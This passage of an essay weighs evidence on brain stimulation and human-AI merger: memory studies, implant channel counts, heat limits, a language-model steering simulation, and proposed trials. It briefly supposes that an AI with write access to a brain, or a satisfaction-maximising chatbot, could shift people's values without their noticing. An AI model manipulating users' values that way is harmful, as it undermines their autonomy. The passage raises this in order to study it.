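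Results from the wider record are also mixed. *Reporting Guidelines and Issues to Consider for Using Intracranial Brain Stimulation* lists 11 studies, from the first experiments up to the one by Jacobs's team. Six found that stimulation impaired memory and five found that it improved memory, though one of those improvements was only a trend. In *Direct Stimulation of Human Hippocampus During Verbal Associative Encoding Enhances Subsequent Memory*, Jun, Kim and Chung (2019) then found that stimulating the hippocampus improved recall of word pairs, although others had found that stimulation there harmed memory.

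Results have been steadier in the lateral temporal cortex. *Electrical Stimulation Modulates High γ Activity and Human Memory Performance* reports on stimulation of four brain regions in 22 patients, and this was the only region where memory improved. In *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*, Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues (2018) tested 25 patients with software that estimated the chance that the person would remember each word. If the chance was below 50 percent, the system stimulated for half a second. This made people about 15 percent more likely to recall a word. They normally recalled about 26 words in 100, so the increase would be about four words.

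In *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation's mnemonic effects* (Ezzyat, Kragel and colleagues, 2023), a labelling error left the software for 13 of the 47 patients untrained, so it stimulated at random. These 13 patients provide a useful comparison. Their recall did not improve, while recall in the other patients rose by 10.4 percent, but the difference between the groups fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Most of the benefit came from electrodes close to the brain's long-distance connections, where recall rose by 28 percent. Fourteen of the 47 patients had also contributed data to an earlier paper, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

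Zhang's data matter for healthy users because patients with better memories seemed to gain less from stimulation. Patients who normally remembered less than 30 percent of the words improved by 21.5 percent with well-timed stimulation. Those who remembered more improved by 2.8 percent, which could easily be chance. Part of this difference may be a statistical effect, since patients who happened to do badly without stimulation would seem to gain more from it. But the randomly stimulated patients showed no such pattern, so this is probably not the whole explanation. The device seems mainly to have prevented lapses, which people with good memories have less often.

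Evidence on cognitive control, the ability to override a habitual response, is thinner. Widge and colleagues asked 14 people with stimulators for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder to pick which of three numbers differed from the other two while ignoring an upsetting picture. With stimulation on, they answered 34 milliseconds faster without making more mistakes. But they were faster on both easy and difficult trials, so the improvement may not be specific to control. When they had to choose between two rewards, stimulation slowed them down. Subthalamic stimulation, by contrast, has been seen to make patients hurry. Herz and colleagues report that two of three studies found more mistakes among these patients' fastest responses. In a later experiment, stimulating only when a person's control lapsed produced larger changes in control.

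These effects are real, and remembering a few more words in a hundred might be worth having for someone with a failing memory. But none of them is close to the tenfold improvements a person would need to keep pace with AI for even a year. The best-supported enhancement in healthy people that Lu and Miao describe is playing quiet tones in time with the slow brain waves of sleep, which requires no implant. Several laboratories have found that this improves memory the next day.

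### How far away is a rich connection?

Advocates can reply that these experiments used a few electrodes and that a merger would use many more. The table gives the approximate number of channels, or separate connections to the brain, in current implants.

| Implant | Channels |
|---|---|
| Synchron's Stentrode | 16 |
| Blackrock Neurotech's Utah array | 128 |
| Neuralink's implant | 1,000 |
| Paradromics' Connexus | 1,600 |
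| Precision Neuroscience's surface array | 4,000 |

One 2026 estimate is that a merger would need a few hundred million channels, assuming that person and machine exchange signals in the form the brain itself uses. At 300 million, that is 75,000 times as many as the largest array in the table has, or about 16 doublings. If the number of channels doubled every two years, this would take about 32 years, but Trent McConaghy's deadline for superintelligent AI is 2034 at the latest.

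Heat may be a harder problem than the number of channels. Even if each channel used only a millionth of a watt, 300 million of them would give off 300 watts, about 15 times as much as the brain does. The implant would probably need an external power supply, optical cables and a cooling system with pipes through the skull, and regulators are unlikely to approve that for healthy people. Delay is also a problem, since Lu and Miao report that complicated systems can take more than half a second between recording and response, while Vitalik Buterin hoped for exchanges in milliseconds.

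The estimate could be far too high. AI is good at guessing what people mean from very little information, so a useful link might need thousands of channels instead of millions. Merge Labs hopes to avoid electrodes entirely.

The limits also apply much more to the benefits of merger than to its risks. A typical DBS lead has four or eight contacts, and that was enough to change Mr. B.'s favourite singer and to cause a mania that put a Dutch patient in debt. Changing someone's mood takes far less bandwidth than sharing their thoughts. An early merger device could therefore affect what people want even if it is too weak to help them keep up with AI.

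### Simulating a merger

Nobody can ethically connect a healthy person's brain to an AI just to study the effects. In *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Constanze Albrecht, Pat Pataranutaporn and their colleagues at the MIT Media Lab used a large language model as a substitute for the person. They gave a second system, the "AI-Symbiont", read and write access to the model's internal activity.

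Researchers record a model's activity on two contrasting sets of inputs, then subtract the second set's average activity from the first's to get a direction *v*. Adding a multiple of *v* to the activity as the model works pushes it towards the first set, and subtracting it pushes the model towards the second. The Symbiont's pushes improved the model's performance when they suited the task, but worsened it by a larger amount when they didn't. The team concluded that the risks of badly aimed brain stimulation may be much greater than the benefits of well-aimed stimulation.

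The lopsided result is believable, but it may have little to do with brains. If a system's score is 100 − *x*², where *x* is its distance from its best setting, a push in the wrong direction loses more than an equal push in the right direction gains. At a distance of 3, for example, the system scores 91. A push of 2 towards the best setting raises the score by 8, to 99, while a push of 2 away from it lowers the score by 16, to 75. If the system starts at a distance of 1, a push of 2 in the right direction overshoots and gains nothing, which resembles what Zhang's team found in patients with good memories.

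The simulation gives a mild reason to expect that healthy people have more to lose than to gain from stimulation. We can't infer from it how much more, because a language model isn't a brain. The simulation measured the model's performance, but a merger could change what a person uses their abilities for without impairing those abilities.

### Better evidence

Some of the missing evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Surgeons could implant stimulators in everyone in a trial, then switch on a random half three months before the rest. Before surgery and at the end of those three months, researchers would ask patients to rank what matters to them and give them choices with real consequences, such as how to divide a sum of money between themselves and a charity. Because all the patients would have had the operation, any difference between the groups would come from the stimulation or from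 changes in medication, and doctors could hold medication steady until the second test.

Such a trial has to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, each group needs roughly 16/*d*² people. This means 64 people per group for a medium-sized difference of 0.5 and 400 for a small one of 0.2. EARLYSTIM, with about 125 people in each group, could have detected a difference of about 0.36. Several hospitals would have to pool their patients to detect a smaller one.

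Ultrasound would let researchers study similar questions in healthy people. They could aim a weak, brief dose at a reward area of the brain in one session and at an unrelated area in another, without telling the volunteers which was which. They could then see whether the volunteers' choices differed between sessions, and for how long.

Testing the argument about goals would require a different experiment, probably in animals. Two programs could control identical stimulators, with the same electrodes and current limits, in monkeys that choose between two kinds of food. One program would be rewarded for keeping the monkey alert, and the other for each time the monkey chose the cheaper food. If the second program shifted the monkeys' preferences much further than the first, the difference would have to come from its goal, because both programs could alter the brain in the same ways.

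Trials with chatbots could begin at once and easily recruit 400 people per group. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to six months with an assistant trained either to maximise their satisfaction or to be accurate, then compare their values with those they recorded at the start. If conversation alone changed people's values substantially without their noticing, it would be hard to justify giving the same AI write access to a brain. Finding no change would be weaker evidence about implants, because the volunteers could always disagree with what they read.
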